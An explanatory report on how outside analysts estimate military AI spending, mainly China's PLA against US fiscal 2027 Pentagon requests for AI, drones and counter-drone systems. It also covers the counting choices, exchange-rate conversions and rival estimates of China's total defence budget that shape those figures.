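# State investment in military AI by China, North Korea and other countries, and how outsiders estimate it

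## What military AI spending is and why outsiders have to estimate it

Military AI spending is government money used to develop, buy or run artificial intelligence for armed forces. China announces a defence budget but gives almost no breakdown of it. North Korea releases so little information that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which keeps a widely used database of military budgets, leaves the country out of its world total, according to SIPRI's *Sources and methods*. Nearly all figures for either country's military AI spending therefore come from outside analysts, who infer them from contracts, science budgets and any other documents they can get.

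News outlets still repeat one of those numbers. On 4 December 2026, CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* reported that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, probably spends "more than $1.6 billion each year" on AI. Hindustan Times' *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* carried the same figure a day later. Both outlets attributed it to a 2020 study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, but the study came out in October 2021. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) took the AI share of contracts from April to November 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and applied it to the PLA's equipment budget.

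As of December 2026, the available figure for the Chinese military's AI spending dates from 2020 and is given only as "more than" a certain amount. Calculating the actual total would require the PLA's accounts for every project, including secret ones, the accounts of the state-owned arms makers, and a list of the civilian science grants that end up in military laboratories. It would also require a rule for deciding whether a drone with an autopilot counts as AI. Nobody outside the Chinese government has those accounts, and the government itself has quite possibly never added them up.

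### What the money pays for

Most military AI money goes on research, purchase or operation.

Research money pays for technology that does not work yet or has not been built into a weapon. Fedasiuk and colleagues found laboratories with ties to the Chinese military working on AI-based target recognition, software that picks out a ship or a vehicle in sensor data. Such research also needs equipment. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the US bars from export to China, for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick describe this and several other requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

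The simplest form of military AI spending is a purchase. In the summer of 2020, for example, the Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space and cyber operations, ordered autonomous underwater vehicles from a company called Tianhe Defense.

Operation covers the cost of running AI, such as computing time in a data centre. McFaul and Bresnick describe a July 2024 request for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer (a core hour is one processor core working for one hour), from a supplier able to provide Nvidia chips. The unit would be renting the computing time and would own no hardware afterwards. A unit with its own data centre would pay for electricity and technicians instead, and an outsider would have little chance of recognising either bill as AI spending.

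Chinese accounts do not separate these kinds of spending. The "equipment" line in China's defence budget combines research, testing, purchase, maintenance, transport and storage, according to SIPRI's *Frequently asked questions*. When Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote, 2017 was the last year for which even that much detail was available.

### Who spends it

The PLA's service branches made 3,726 of the 18,354 unclassified equipment awards that Fedasiuk and colleagues collected for 2020, or about one in five. Most of the others came from state-owned defence companies, such as the aircraft maker AVIC and the space and missile group CASC, and their hundreds of subsidiaries. Regional commands and military research institutes made the rest. The institutes include the Academy of Military Sciences and the National University of Defense Technology, both under the Central Military Commission, which commands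 the armed forces.

The service branches made a little over half of the AI awards. Roughly one in twenty of their awards concerned AI or autonomy, compared with one in fifty across all buyers.

State-owned firms both sell and buy, which makes it easy to count the same spending twice. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found that CASC was among the biggest winners of the PLA's AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. In 2020, CASC ordered a "3D intelligent collision avoidance system" from a state research institute. If the air force pays CASC for a drone, and the price includes collision-avoidance software that CASC bought from another supplier, an analyst who adds the two contracts together counts the software twice.

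### Intelligentization and military-civil fusion

Intelligentization is the PLA's word for modernising through AI and autonomous systems. It follows mechanization (modern vehicles and platforms) and informatization (networks, data and precision weapons), though the phases overlap, and some units were still replacing towed guns when others had data links. The term entered China's defence white papers in 2015. In 2017 Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed up the process, according to CSET's *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, and in July 2026 he called for gradually building "an intelligent military system", in the wording of Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). The word is a poor guide to spending because suppliers and buyers attach it to almost anything. Nearly all the vehicle contracts that Fedasiuk and colleagues reviewed had "intelligent" in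 the description, and they could not tell which of the vehicles used machine learning.

Military-civil fusion is the policy of drawing civilian firms, universities and technology into military work. One forerunner was Deng Xiaoping's 1978 drive to have arms makers produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present version in 2007, and Xi made it a pillar of defence policy. McFaul and colleagues found that close to three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two PLA contracts for AI in 2023 and 2024 were companies that reported no state ownership. Officials now use the phrase less in public, although McFaul and colleagues see no change in the aims. In Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the July 2026 session, Xi refers to an "integrated national strategic system", the goal that fusion was meant to serve, so an analyst who searches only for the old phrase will miss current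 policy. Fusion also makes military spending harder to track, because when a commercial laboratory trains a language model with its own money and the PLA then adopts it, the training cost does not appear in any defence account.

### What an outsider can read

| Source | What an analyst can learn from it | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official budgets | The announced total and, rarely, its broad division | Individual projects; military costs in other ministries' accounts |
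| Procurement notices | What a unit wants or has ordered, sometimes with supplier and price | Most classified work; whether the product does its job |
| Research papers | Which problems a military laboratory is working on | Cost; whether anyone builds the result |
| Patents | Who claims a technique | Whether anyone uses it, and for what |
| State media | What leaders want, and what they want others to see | Money; how much of a display is working equipment |
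| Satellite images | Buildings, ships, aircraft, test sites | Software |
| Company records | Founding date, registered capital, declared owners | Informal ties to the state |
| Leaks and defectors | Occasional detail from inside a secret programme | How typical the detail is, and often whether it is true |

Estimates of China's military AI spending rely mostly on procurement notices published by the PLA. Fedasiuk and colleagues had 66,207 from eight months of 2020. About a quarter were marked confidential or secret, and the most sensitive programmes probably never appear. McFaul and colleagues found 2,857 AI award notices for 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, about a sixth of what the estimate of $1.6 billion a year would come to over the same two years. Secret programmes and gaps in the collection may explain the difference, or the method behind the $1.6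 billion may have scaled up too far, and the notices alone are not enough to tell which.

State media and parades show many military systems but not what they cost. The September 2025 parade in Beijing featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Nine months later, the experts interviewed for Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) still thought the true extent of China's military AI was unclear.

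Leaks are unpredictable, and the PLA works to prevent them. It disqualified one agency that handled its equipment tenders because it kept many confidential documents on unprotected computers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets*.

Several of these sources are becoming less available. In February 2025 China's internet regulator banned people from spreading undisclosed military information online, including details of weapons tests. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) reports that the air force and navy newspapers went offline some years ago and that the last defence white paper is more than seven years old. In 2022 and 2023 several databases, including the company register Qichacha and the academic library CNKI, cut off foreign users.

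Chinese government websites are often unreachable from abroad for reasons other than secrecy. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through connections in 14 countries. More than half were unreachable from abroad, but only about a tenth of the sites showed deliberate blocking. Poor network links explained most of the other failures.

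Tessa Baker, then a CSET official, warned in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) that the loss of Chinese data could lead to exaggerated views of the country's advances. It could presumably also lead analysts to miss real advances, and it makes estimates harder to check. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals, which are published calls for suppliers to bid. Those documents are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual ones, so a reader who wants to check them has to write to CSET.

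### Intention, spending and capability

Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read concern finding American ships and submarines. If a Chinese naval institute publishes a request for software that detects submarines in sonar data, that is evidence of intention. If it later announces a winning bidder and a price, that is evidence of spending, or more precisely of a promise to spend. The navy gains the capability only when the software finds submarines at sea and a crew knows how to act on its reports. A project can fail at any stage before then.

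Analysts do not always distinguish purchases from capability. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat a contract award as "ultimately" a signal of capability because the buyer "ostensibly received" the goods. That seems generous, since much of the software in this field never leaves the trial stage. Probasco and colleagues are more careful with the purchase requests they studied. Most were for small sums on short schedules, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, which looks like experimentation.

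Even a perfect spending figure would be a poor measure of military strength, because spending is the money that goes in each year, while capability builds up over decades. SIPRI gives the example of Russia, which kept the Soviet nuclear arsenal even though its military spending collapsed after 1991. Corruption can also divert money before it buys anything. SIPRI would be fairly confident that a country spending $50 billion a year on its forces is stronger than one spending $5 billion, but in general it advises considerable scepticism about inferring capability from budgets.

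Spending on AI can also understate a military's capability. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units asking for systems built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models openly. A unit that installs one gets a capable system for roughly the price of the hardware and integration, which would be trivial next to what the model cost to develop.

### Floors, ceilings and currencies

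CSET published the $1.6 billion as a floor, the lowest amount it thought the true figure could be, because much AI money goes into research rather than finished equipment and the most expensive projects are probably classified. Fedasiuk and colleagues compared it with an estimated maximum, or ceiling, from earlier CSET work of about $2.7 billion for defence-related AI research in 2018, and concluded that the total lies in the low billions. Because the floor measures equipment and the ceiling measures research, a country's combined spending on both could exceed the ceiling.

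Currency conversion can change an estimate as much as any of this. At the market exchange rate, China's official 2026 defence budget of 1.91 trillion yuan is about $277 billion, according to *Китай намерен провести модернизацию Вооруженных сил* (2026) from TsAMTO, a Russian arms-trade research centre. That is 6.9 yuan to the dollar. The market rate reflects international supply and demand for currencies, and it can badly understate what a yuan buys inside China.

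Purchasing power parity rates convert a budget according to what money buys in each country. If a yuan bought twice as much at home as the market rate implies, the same budget would be worth $554 billion, with no change in the number of soldiers or missiles. Doubling is plausible, since SIPRI calculated from 2014 data that switching to purchasing power parity raised military spending in developing and transition countries by a median factor of 2.13. SIPRI still uses market rates because parity rates are based mostly on the prices of civilian goods, while conscripts probably cost less than those prices suggest and advanced weapons much more. No single rate converts AI spending correctly either, because a programmer in Chengdu earns a Chinese salary, while a Chinese laboratory pays at least as much as anyone else for an Nvidia processor.

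## Deciding what to count

Anyone who adds up military AI spending must first make four choices, each of which can change the total by more than the exchange rate does.

An analyst can count only systems that use machine learning, all software that suppliers call intelligent, or every vehicle without a crew on board. The analyst also has to choose whether to count spending on research, purchase, operation or some mix. Another choice is whose spending to include, since intelligence agencies, science ministries and private companies also pay for things that soldiers end up using. The total also depends on the stage at which the analyst counts the money. A government announces a sum or requests it from a legislature, the legislature appropriates some of it (gives officials permission to spend it), and the officials spend it, sometimes years later.

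The US defence budget is useful for testing these choices because the Pentagon (the defence department, which has used the name Department of War since September 2025) publishes most of it line by line. The US fiscal year 2027 runs from October 2026 to September 2027.

### One drone programme, three figures

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) is a Pentagon office that tests drones and the software for operating many of them together. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested about $54.6 billion for it for fiscal 2027, some 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*.

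Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the base budget, which Congress funds through ordinary annual spending bills. The other $53.6 billion was "mandatory" money, which here means the Pentagon hoped to get it through reconciliation, as Cushman explains in *Pentagon budget 2027*. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Some sources give only the mandatory $53.6 billion, while others include the base budget and give $54.6 billion.

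The figure of about $75 billion covers all drones and all defences against drones, whichever office pays. The parts are in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026):

- $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, of which $39.2 billion is DAWG's mandatory money
- $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems, of which $14.4 billion is DAWG's mandatory money

The two DAWG pieces add up to $53.6 billion. The remaining $14.8 billion and $6.2 billion add up to $21 billion, which brings the total to $74.6 billion. Officials gave reporters the same split, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) rounds the total to $75 billion.

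The slides for that briefing, the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* (2026), reach "over $74B" differently, by adding $20.6 billion for "other" autonomous systems to the $53.6 billion. That $20.6 billion matches the counter-drone total in the Overview Book, most of which is already inside the $53.6 billion, so the slide may use the wrong number. If so, the error barely changes the total, because the $14.4 billion counted twice nearly equals the $14.8 billion left out. Other overlaps cause larger errors. For example, adding the Overview Book's three headline figures ($53.6 billion, $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion) gives $128.2 billion, which counts DAWG's mandatory request twice.

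The 240-fold increase is also misleading. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the 2027 request brings unmanned efforts from across the department under coordinated oversight for the first time. The money was scattered in the 2026 request. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) describes a search for words such as "autonomous" that found those 348 lines. They totaled $13.4 billion, and the Pentagon requested another $3.1 billion for counter-drone work. On a comparable basis, the request for drones and counter-drone systems rose from $16.5 billion to $74.6 billion, about four and a half times as much. Without DAWG's mandatory money, the request for autonomous and remotely operated systems is $14.8 billion, only a tenth more than in 2026.

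### The lines for AI itself

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion under the heading of AI for fiscal 2027. One chapter of the Overview Book describes this as money for AI and for joint command and control (the effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across the services), while another describes it only as investment in AI.

The largest part, $46 billion, is for government-owned computing infrastructure, which the Department of War justifies partly as a way to win an "AI arms race". Another $6.8 billion is for building AI into weapons, other systems and office work. The Maven Smart System, AI software that helps commanders make decisions, and the Joint Fires Network, a prototype for coordinating long-range strikes, together get $2.3 billion. Research on AI techniques gets $2.2 billion. These four items total $57.3 billion, and the department does not itemise the other $1.2 billion in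 that list. Some of it may be for the War Data Platform, which integrates the department's data.

Some sources give much smaller figures for the $46 billion programme because they give only one part of it. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the programme into $12.3 billion for operations, $4.2 billion for purchases by the Pentagon's information systems agency and $29.5 billion for purchases by the Secretary's office. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* gives the $4.2 billion figure, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) gives the $29.5 billion figure.

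Only the $4.2 billion line has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. The $29.5 billion line is titled "Major Equipment, OSD", so a search of the line titles for AI would miss the biggest AI purchase in the budget. It would also miss $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", which sits under "Multi-Domain Joint Operations" and whose details are classified. Estimates of Chinese spending that depend on keywords in contract descriptions may miss purchases in the same way.

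Fiscal 2026 has no comparable AI total. The list of innovation spending in the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2025) has a line for autonomous systems but none for AI. The closest figure is $1.2 billion for the software that autonomous vehicles run on, part of the $13.4 billion reported in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. Congress also put about $1.4 billion into command and control through the 2025 reconciliation law, including $400 million for the Joint Fires Network, according to Janes. The computing programme itself had no funding in 2025 or 2026. These two requests can't show how fast US military AI spending is growing, because the Pentagon changed which spending it adds up.

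### Research money that buys containers

The whole $53.6 billion of DAWG's mandatory request is in the research and development account. The Department of War divides it like this:

| Purpose | Request |
| --- | --- |
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Counter-drone defences | $14.4 billion |
| Logistics, including leased sites and thousands of container platforms | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | $4.5 billion |
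| Personnel, exercises and sustainment | $4.3 billion |

Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the budget with the acting comptroller, defended the label to reporters. He argued that the group would buy small batches of designs that keep changing, which research money allows. That may be sensible budgeting, but an analyst who used the research account to measure research would be off by tens of billions of dollars. Only the $4.5 billion is clearly for AI-type software.

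It isn't always obvious who is paying for what. The Pentagon's budget would fund the new data centres, but the intelligence agencies would use them too, so an analyst who wants to count only spending on the armed forces should leave out some of the cost. Conversely, the US defence budget presumably omits most of the cost of training the commercial AI models that Pentagon staff use through GenAI.mil, just as China's does for the DeepSeek models used by the PLA.

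### What Congress did with the request

As of 5 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the 2027 request. It handles the base budget through authorization bills, which set policy and approve amounts, and appropriations bills, which provide the money. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House-passed authorization bill, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version and the House Appropriations Committee's bill all included the $1 billion requested for DAWG in the base budget. The Senate committee wanted to withhold some of that money until the Pentagon delivered reports that Congress had already required.

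The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, which House appropriators called "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. In November the Republican majority on the Senate Appropriations Committee released a bill to move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into ordinary spending. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists an additional $3 billion for DAWG. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, DAWG would get about 7% of what the Pentagon requested for it.

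By then the Republicans had lost both chambers in the midterm elections, and Democrats were due to take control in January. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably fail, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. A stopgap law kept spending largely at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Representative Joe Courtney expected Congress to extend it into March, with exceptions for some urgent programmes. Unless DAWG gets an exception, its funding will presumably stay at about $226 million a year.

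Requests can also turn out too low. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested a total of $961.6 billion and ended up with $1,009.1 billion, mostly because it planned to use nearly all the money from the 2025 reconciliation law in that one year.

Even after money is appropriated, it can take years to spend. DAWG would have had up to five years to use its $53.6 billion, the Pentagon official told Task & Purpose. If spread evenly, that would be $10.7 billion a year. The official expected heavier spending in the early years, but a chart that put the whole amount in 2027 would still show a spike in spending that the Pentagon never planned.

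The 34-to-1 ratio between DAWG's $54.6 billion and CSET's $1.6 billion for the PLA is misleading. The US figure is a request for 2027 that Congress has mostly not granted, and it includes shipping containers. The Chinese figure is a lower bound based on contracts awarded in 2020, so US totals for that year are a much fairer match.

### Several totals from one budget

Every total in this table comes from the fiscal 2027 request except the last, which is what DAWG actually received the year before.

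| What the analyst counts | Total | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on AI techniques | $2.2 billion | How much does the Pentagon want to put into improving AI itself? |
| That research, AI built into military systems, Maven and the Joint Fires Network, and DAWG's autonomy software | $15.8 billion | How much is for developing and using AI, leaving out data centres and vehicles? |
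| Everything under the AI and command-and-control heading | $58.5 billion | How much is for AI, including the computers it runs on? |
| All drones and counter-drone systems | $74.6 billion | How much is for fighting with and against unmanned systems? |
| AI, command and control, drones and counter-drone systems | up to $133.1 billion | What is the most that anyone could plausibly call AI and autonomy? |
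| DAWG's fiscal 2026 money | $0.2 billion | What did the new drone office have before the proposed increase? |

The widest total from the request is up to $133.1 billion, about 60 times the narrowest. It could be lower because some of the $6.8 billion for building AI into military systems may pay for drone software, which the drone total would already include.

CSET's estimate for China counted equipment contracts for AI or autonomy, and no row matches that definition. An analyst would have to build a comparable total by picking out the purchases and dropping most of the counter-drone money, since an interceptor doesn't count as AI just because it targets drones.

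### A piloted drone with a tracking aid

The hardest cases are single products that are partly AI. In a made-up example, an army buys 10,000 small attack drones at $2,000 each. A soldier flies each drone over a video link and picks the target. An AI module, which accounts for $200 of the price, keeps the drone on course over the last few hundred metres even if jamming cuts the link. Military AI spending is $2 million if only the modules count and $20 million if the whole drones do.

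Counting the drone's full price as AI spending is defensible. Under heavy jamming, a drone without the AI module might be close to useless, so the AI is arguably what makes the weapon worth buying. The full price is the right figure for estimating how much an army spends on weapons that depend on AI.

Someone worried about weapons that choose their own targets could reasonably count none of it, because here a person chooses the targets.

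The $2 million for the modules seems to be the best estimate of spending on AI, because it is the extra money the army paid to have AI. It is also the hardest number to get, since a supplier may quote one price for the whole drone. If the tracking aid is a software update for a camera and chip the drone already carries, the extra price could be almost zero, even though the weapon has become much better. The cost of developing the software would then appear in a research budget, in a company's accounts, or nowhere an outsider can see.

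The Pentagon's drone totals use the "all" rule, so they include aircraft with little or no AI, such as "remotely operated" ones that people fly from the ground. In the 2026 request, $9.4 billion of the $13.4 billion was for unmanned and remotely operated aircraft. If AI made up a tenth of their value, as in the invented example, the "part" rule would give $940 million, and the "none" rule could give zero. The difference between the "all" and "part" figures is more than five times CSET's floor for the PLA.

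Where a contract gives a separate price for the AI, an analyst should use it. Where it doesn't, the full price can serve as a ceiling and zero as a floor. The analyst has to apply the same rule to every country in a comparison. Suppose two armies bought identical drones, with the AI module making up a tenth of the price. If an analyst counted the whole drone for one army and only the module for the other, the first would appear to spend ten times as much on AI.

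## Estimating China's total military budget

Most estimates of Chinese military AI spending are calculated as a share of a larger figure, such as the PLA's equipment budget in CSET's estimate, so any error in that figure carries over to the result. If AI accounted for a hypothetical 1% of China's military spending, that would be $2.3 billion a year based on the government's announced budget for 2024, but $7.1 billion based on one think tank's estimate for 2022.

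### The announced budget

China's official military budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, 7% more than in 2025 before adjusting for inflation, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a page that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) keeps up to date. The dollar value of an official budget depends on the date of the exchange rate. CSIS values the 2025 budget at $244.8 billion using the rate on the day of the announcement, and at $250.3 billion using the average rate for the year. The $5.5 billion difference is more than three times CSET's lower bound for the PLA's AI spending.

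The Chinese government publishes only a rough division of its military budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Its 2019 defence white paper gives this breakdown for 2010 to 2017, and *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (Tian and Su, 2021) reproduces the figures. Equipment spending rose over that period from 177 billion yuan, a third of the budget, to 429 billion, or 41%. China has also sent breakdowns to the United Nations for some later years, and the latest puts equipment at 42.4% of spending in 2024. The white paper and the UN reports don't corroborate each other, because the white paper's figures came from China's own submissions to the UN, according to the US National Defense University's publisher (NDU Press, 2022).

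CSIS lists several items that China's official defence budget leaves out, including some military research, parts of the space programme, mobilisation funds, recruitment bonuses for college students and the running costs that provinces pay for some bases. The biggest organisation outside the budget is probably the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that answers to the Central Military Commission but is funded from the public security budget. Civilian ministries also pay some soldiers' pensions. Conversely, the defence budget covers disaster relief, which civilian agencies are supposed to reimburse, and the offices and assistants of retired senior officers.

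Chinese officials deny concealing any military spending. In 2020 Zhang Yesui, spokesman for the National People's Congress, said that China had no "hidden military spending" and that "everything is accounted for", according to Lokmat Times' *Analyzing China's defense budget*. In March 2024 the defence ministry called the budget "open, transparent, reasonable and appropriate".

Some of the omissions from China's official defence budget are defensible. The government publishes its spending on the armed police and on many military pensions under other headings, and other countries also split up their accounts. The US pays for nuclear warheads through its energy department, and India's paramilitaries come under its home ministry. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024), in the peer-reviewed study *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, calculated that 30% of China's defence spending falls outside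 its official budget, against 31% to 36% for the United States. However, the American items are public, while there is no published total for Chinese military research.

### Adding the missing items

SIPRI (2026) estimates that China spent $336 billion on its military in 2025, and the London-based International Institute for Strategic Studies puts the figure at $341 billion. Both estimates are more than a third above the official budget. By SIPRI's estimates, the United States spent $954 billion in 2025, or 2.8 times as much as China, down from 3.2 times in 2024. The ratio fell partly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine through the Pentagon. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending, so American spending can fall without any cut to American forces.

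In 2021, Tian and Su revised SIPRI's method for estimating China's military spending, with estimates up to 2019. They added five items to the official budget, totaling 448 billion yuan, or 27% of the new total of 1.66 trillion, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China's military modernization is a threat to global security* (2021). Tian and Su give figures for four of the items, and subtracting these leaves about 173 billion yuan for the fifth, research.

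| Item added for 2019 | Billion yuan | Where the figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military research outside the defence budget | about 173 | An assumed share of central government science spending |
| Pensions and payments to former soldiers | 140 | Published state accounts |
| People's Armed Police | 124 | Published state accounts |
| Coast guard | 11 | Half of an outside estimate, scaled up with the growth of the fleet |
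| Military construction | 0.1 | Published finance ministry documents |

Published accounts support nearly three-fifths of the addition. The research figure is the largest and the weakest, and any AI money outside the defence budget is most likely to be there. It relies on work by Yutao Sun and Cong Cao, who found how much of the central science budget for 2011 to 2014 went to civilian agencies that disclose their spending. SIPRI assumes that the rest went to agencies with military or security roles and that 90% of it was for military purposes. It then carries the 2011 figure forward at the growth rate of central science spending, so the estimate doesn't account for any change in the military's share since 2011. Tian and Su themselves call the result "highly uncertain".

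Assumptions like these can last for decades. SIPRI used to assume that 5% of government construction spending was military, based on data from 1949 to 1979. For 2019 that gave 69 billion yuan, but Tian and Su found that finance ministry documents listed 96 million yuan for military construction, about 700 times less. The old estimate was based on little evidence, though some military construction may appear under other headings. Tian and Su could not work out, for example, how much China had spent on its artificial islands in the South China Sea.

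Analysts had long believed that China paid for foreign weapons from a special account outside the defence budget. When Tian and Su followed the citations, almost all of them led back to one 1999 chapter by Shaoguang Wang, or to no source at all. They phased the arms import item out of SIPRI's estimate. Altogether, this and their other revisions cut SIPRI's total for 2019 by 142 billion yuan.

The Pentagon's estimate is harder to check. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) puts China's 2024 spending at $304 billion to $377 billion, which is 32% to 63% above the announced budget. The department adds the armed police, provincial security spending, veterans' affairs, mobilisation, defence research and capital spending, but gives an amount only for the armed police, about $23.5 billion.

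In December 2024 the Pentagon estimated China's current military spending at $330 billion to $450 billion, using both market exchange rates and purchasing power (Bertuca, 2024, *DOD estimates actual Chinese military spending between $330B and $450B*). A year later the top of its range was $73 billion lower. China hadn't cut its announced budget in between, so the Pentagon presumably changed its method, most likely the currency conversion. Charting the two estimates together would show a fall in Chinese spending that probably never happened.

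### From yuan to dollars

Analysts can convert China's military spending from yuan to dollars using the market exchange rate or purchasing power parity. A third method, replacement costing, estimates what another country would pay for the same forces, without using yuan figures.

Converting a single sum at both the market and purchasing power rates shows how they differ. China's official military budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, of which the 42.4% equipment share is about 708 billion yuan. The purchasing power rates below come from World Bank price surveys of 2017, so the dollar figures are approximate.

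| Rate | Yuan per dollar | Whole budget | Equipment only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market rate, early 2024 | 7.2 | $232 billion | $98 billion |
| Purchasing power parity, whole economy | 4.2 | $398 billion | $169 billion |
| Purchasing power parity, machinery and equipment | 9.3 | not suitable | $76 billion |

The whole-economy rate makes the budget 70% bigger, because it mostly reflects things that are cheap in China, such as food, housing and labour. The equipment rate makes it smaller, because it implies that a dollar's worth of yuan buys less machinery in China than in the United States. Fravel and colleagues attribute this to many Chinese factories' use of imported machine tools and robots, and to tariffs, sanctions and the cost of learning to use foreign technology, which add to the price.

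They therefore used different rates for different parts of the budget. The personnel rate averages military pay with consumer prices. The rate for operations and training combines market prices for fuel, the whole-economy rate for ammunition and consumer prices for upkeep. They applied the 9.3 rate to equipment. With these rates, the official 2024 budget comes to $321 billion. Adding the missing items brings the total to 2.4 trillion yuan, which is $333 billion at the market rate and $471 billion after the adjustments.

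The $333 billion figure is very close to SIPRI's estimate for the following year. Careful analysts roughly agree on how many yuan China spends, and their dollar totals differ mostly because they convert yuan to dollars differently.

The weakest part of the calculation is probably the equipment rate. It comes from the prices of civilian machinery, much of it imported, but Tian and Su describe China as almost self-sufficient in arms. A missile made from Chinese parts by Chinese workers may well cost less than an American one. Fravel and colleagues reply that replacing foreign technology is expensive, since a country has to pay for failed programmes, training and short production runs. That argument is convincing for jet engines and advanced chips, but less so for patrol boats.

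The treatment of research matters most for AI. Fravel and colleagues added 250.5 billion yuan for research outside the defence budget and converted it at the market rate, so it comes to $34.8 billion in both of their totals. An AI estimate built on that item would be the same before and after their adjustment. An analyst who multiplied it by 1.4, the ratio between the two totals, would be adjusting laboratory spending for the lower cost of soldiers' pay and rations.

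### The estimates near $700 billion

The highest prominent estimate comes from Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Eaglen put China's 2022 spending at $711 billion, close to that year's US defence budget of $742 billion, according to The Bulwark's *China's Getting Ready to Throw Its Weight Around*. (President Trump's claim of over $4 trillion is more than five times as high.)

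Part of the difference comes from the missing items. AEI put spending on the armed police at $45.2 billion by adjusting a 2017 estimate, according to Newsweek's *'True Size' of China's Military Budget Could Match US Spending*. That is nearly double the Pentagon's figure for 2024. Currency conversion may explain some of the gap, but a figure based on a 2017 estimate may also include units that have since left the force. The armed police used to include firefighters, forestry units and gold miners, and spending on the force fell by 40% between 2018 and 2019, after a reform transferred those units to civilian authorities.

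Fravel and colleagues make two main objections to totals of this size. One is that analysts count items for China that they leave out for the United States. A 2020 Heritage Foundation study, for example, removed research from the US budget but compared it with a Chinese figure that included extra research. When Fravel and colleagues counted veterans' care, the coast guard and homeland security for the United States as well, American spending for 2024 rose to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion, making China's $471 billion 36% to 38% of the US total.

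Fravel and colleagues also object that some studies use a special, very favourable exchange rate for Chinese soldiers and the whole-economy rate for everything else, including fighter jets. Robertson (2019), in *International Comparisons of Real Military Purchasing Power*, built military exchange rates for 59 countries and put Chinese military labour at 1.2 yuan to the dollar. Fravel and colleagues checked this rate against real pay. A US Army sergeant with up to two years in the rank earns about $2,730 a month and the Chinese equivalent about 7,300 yuan, which gives 2.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, Chinese military labour costs more than twice as much as Robertson calculated. Fravel and colleagues also doubt that the two sergeants are comparable, since American sergeants do many jobs that the PLA leaves to officers.

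Peter Robertson, an economist at the University of Western Australia, doesn't support the $700 billion figure either. His paper *The Military Rise of China* (2024), also peer-reviewed, found that China's military budget buys 60% more than market exchange rates suggest and equalled 59% of the American budget in 2021. Fravel and colleagues estimate that it buys about 40% more, so the two studies are not far apart on purchasing power. Their comparisons with the United States seem to differ mostly because they use different American totals. Fravel and colleagues' Chinese figure would be 56% of the Pentagon's $846 billion alone, close to Robertson's 59%, but that comparison would be unfair because the Chinese figure includes spending on veterans and the coast guard.

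The two sides also agree on the source of the extra purchasing power. Robertson attributes most of it to China's far larger number of active personnel. That is a good reason to raise an estimate of how large an army China can afford, but analysts can infer very little about AI from it.

Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a laboratory that does research for the US military, argues that market rates are wrong for weapons too, because armed forces buy many of their goods outside the open market and the rates may not fit state-owned firms in a centralised economy. Using its own index of military costs, it estimated China's military budget at about $500 billion for fiscal 2020, nearly double SIPRI's figure and 66% of the US military budget.

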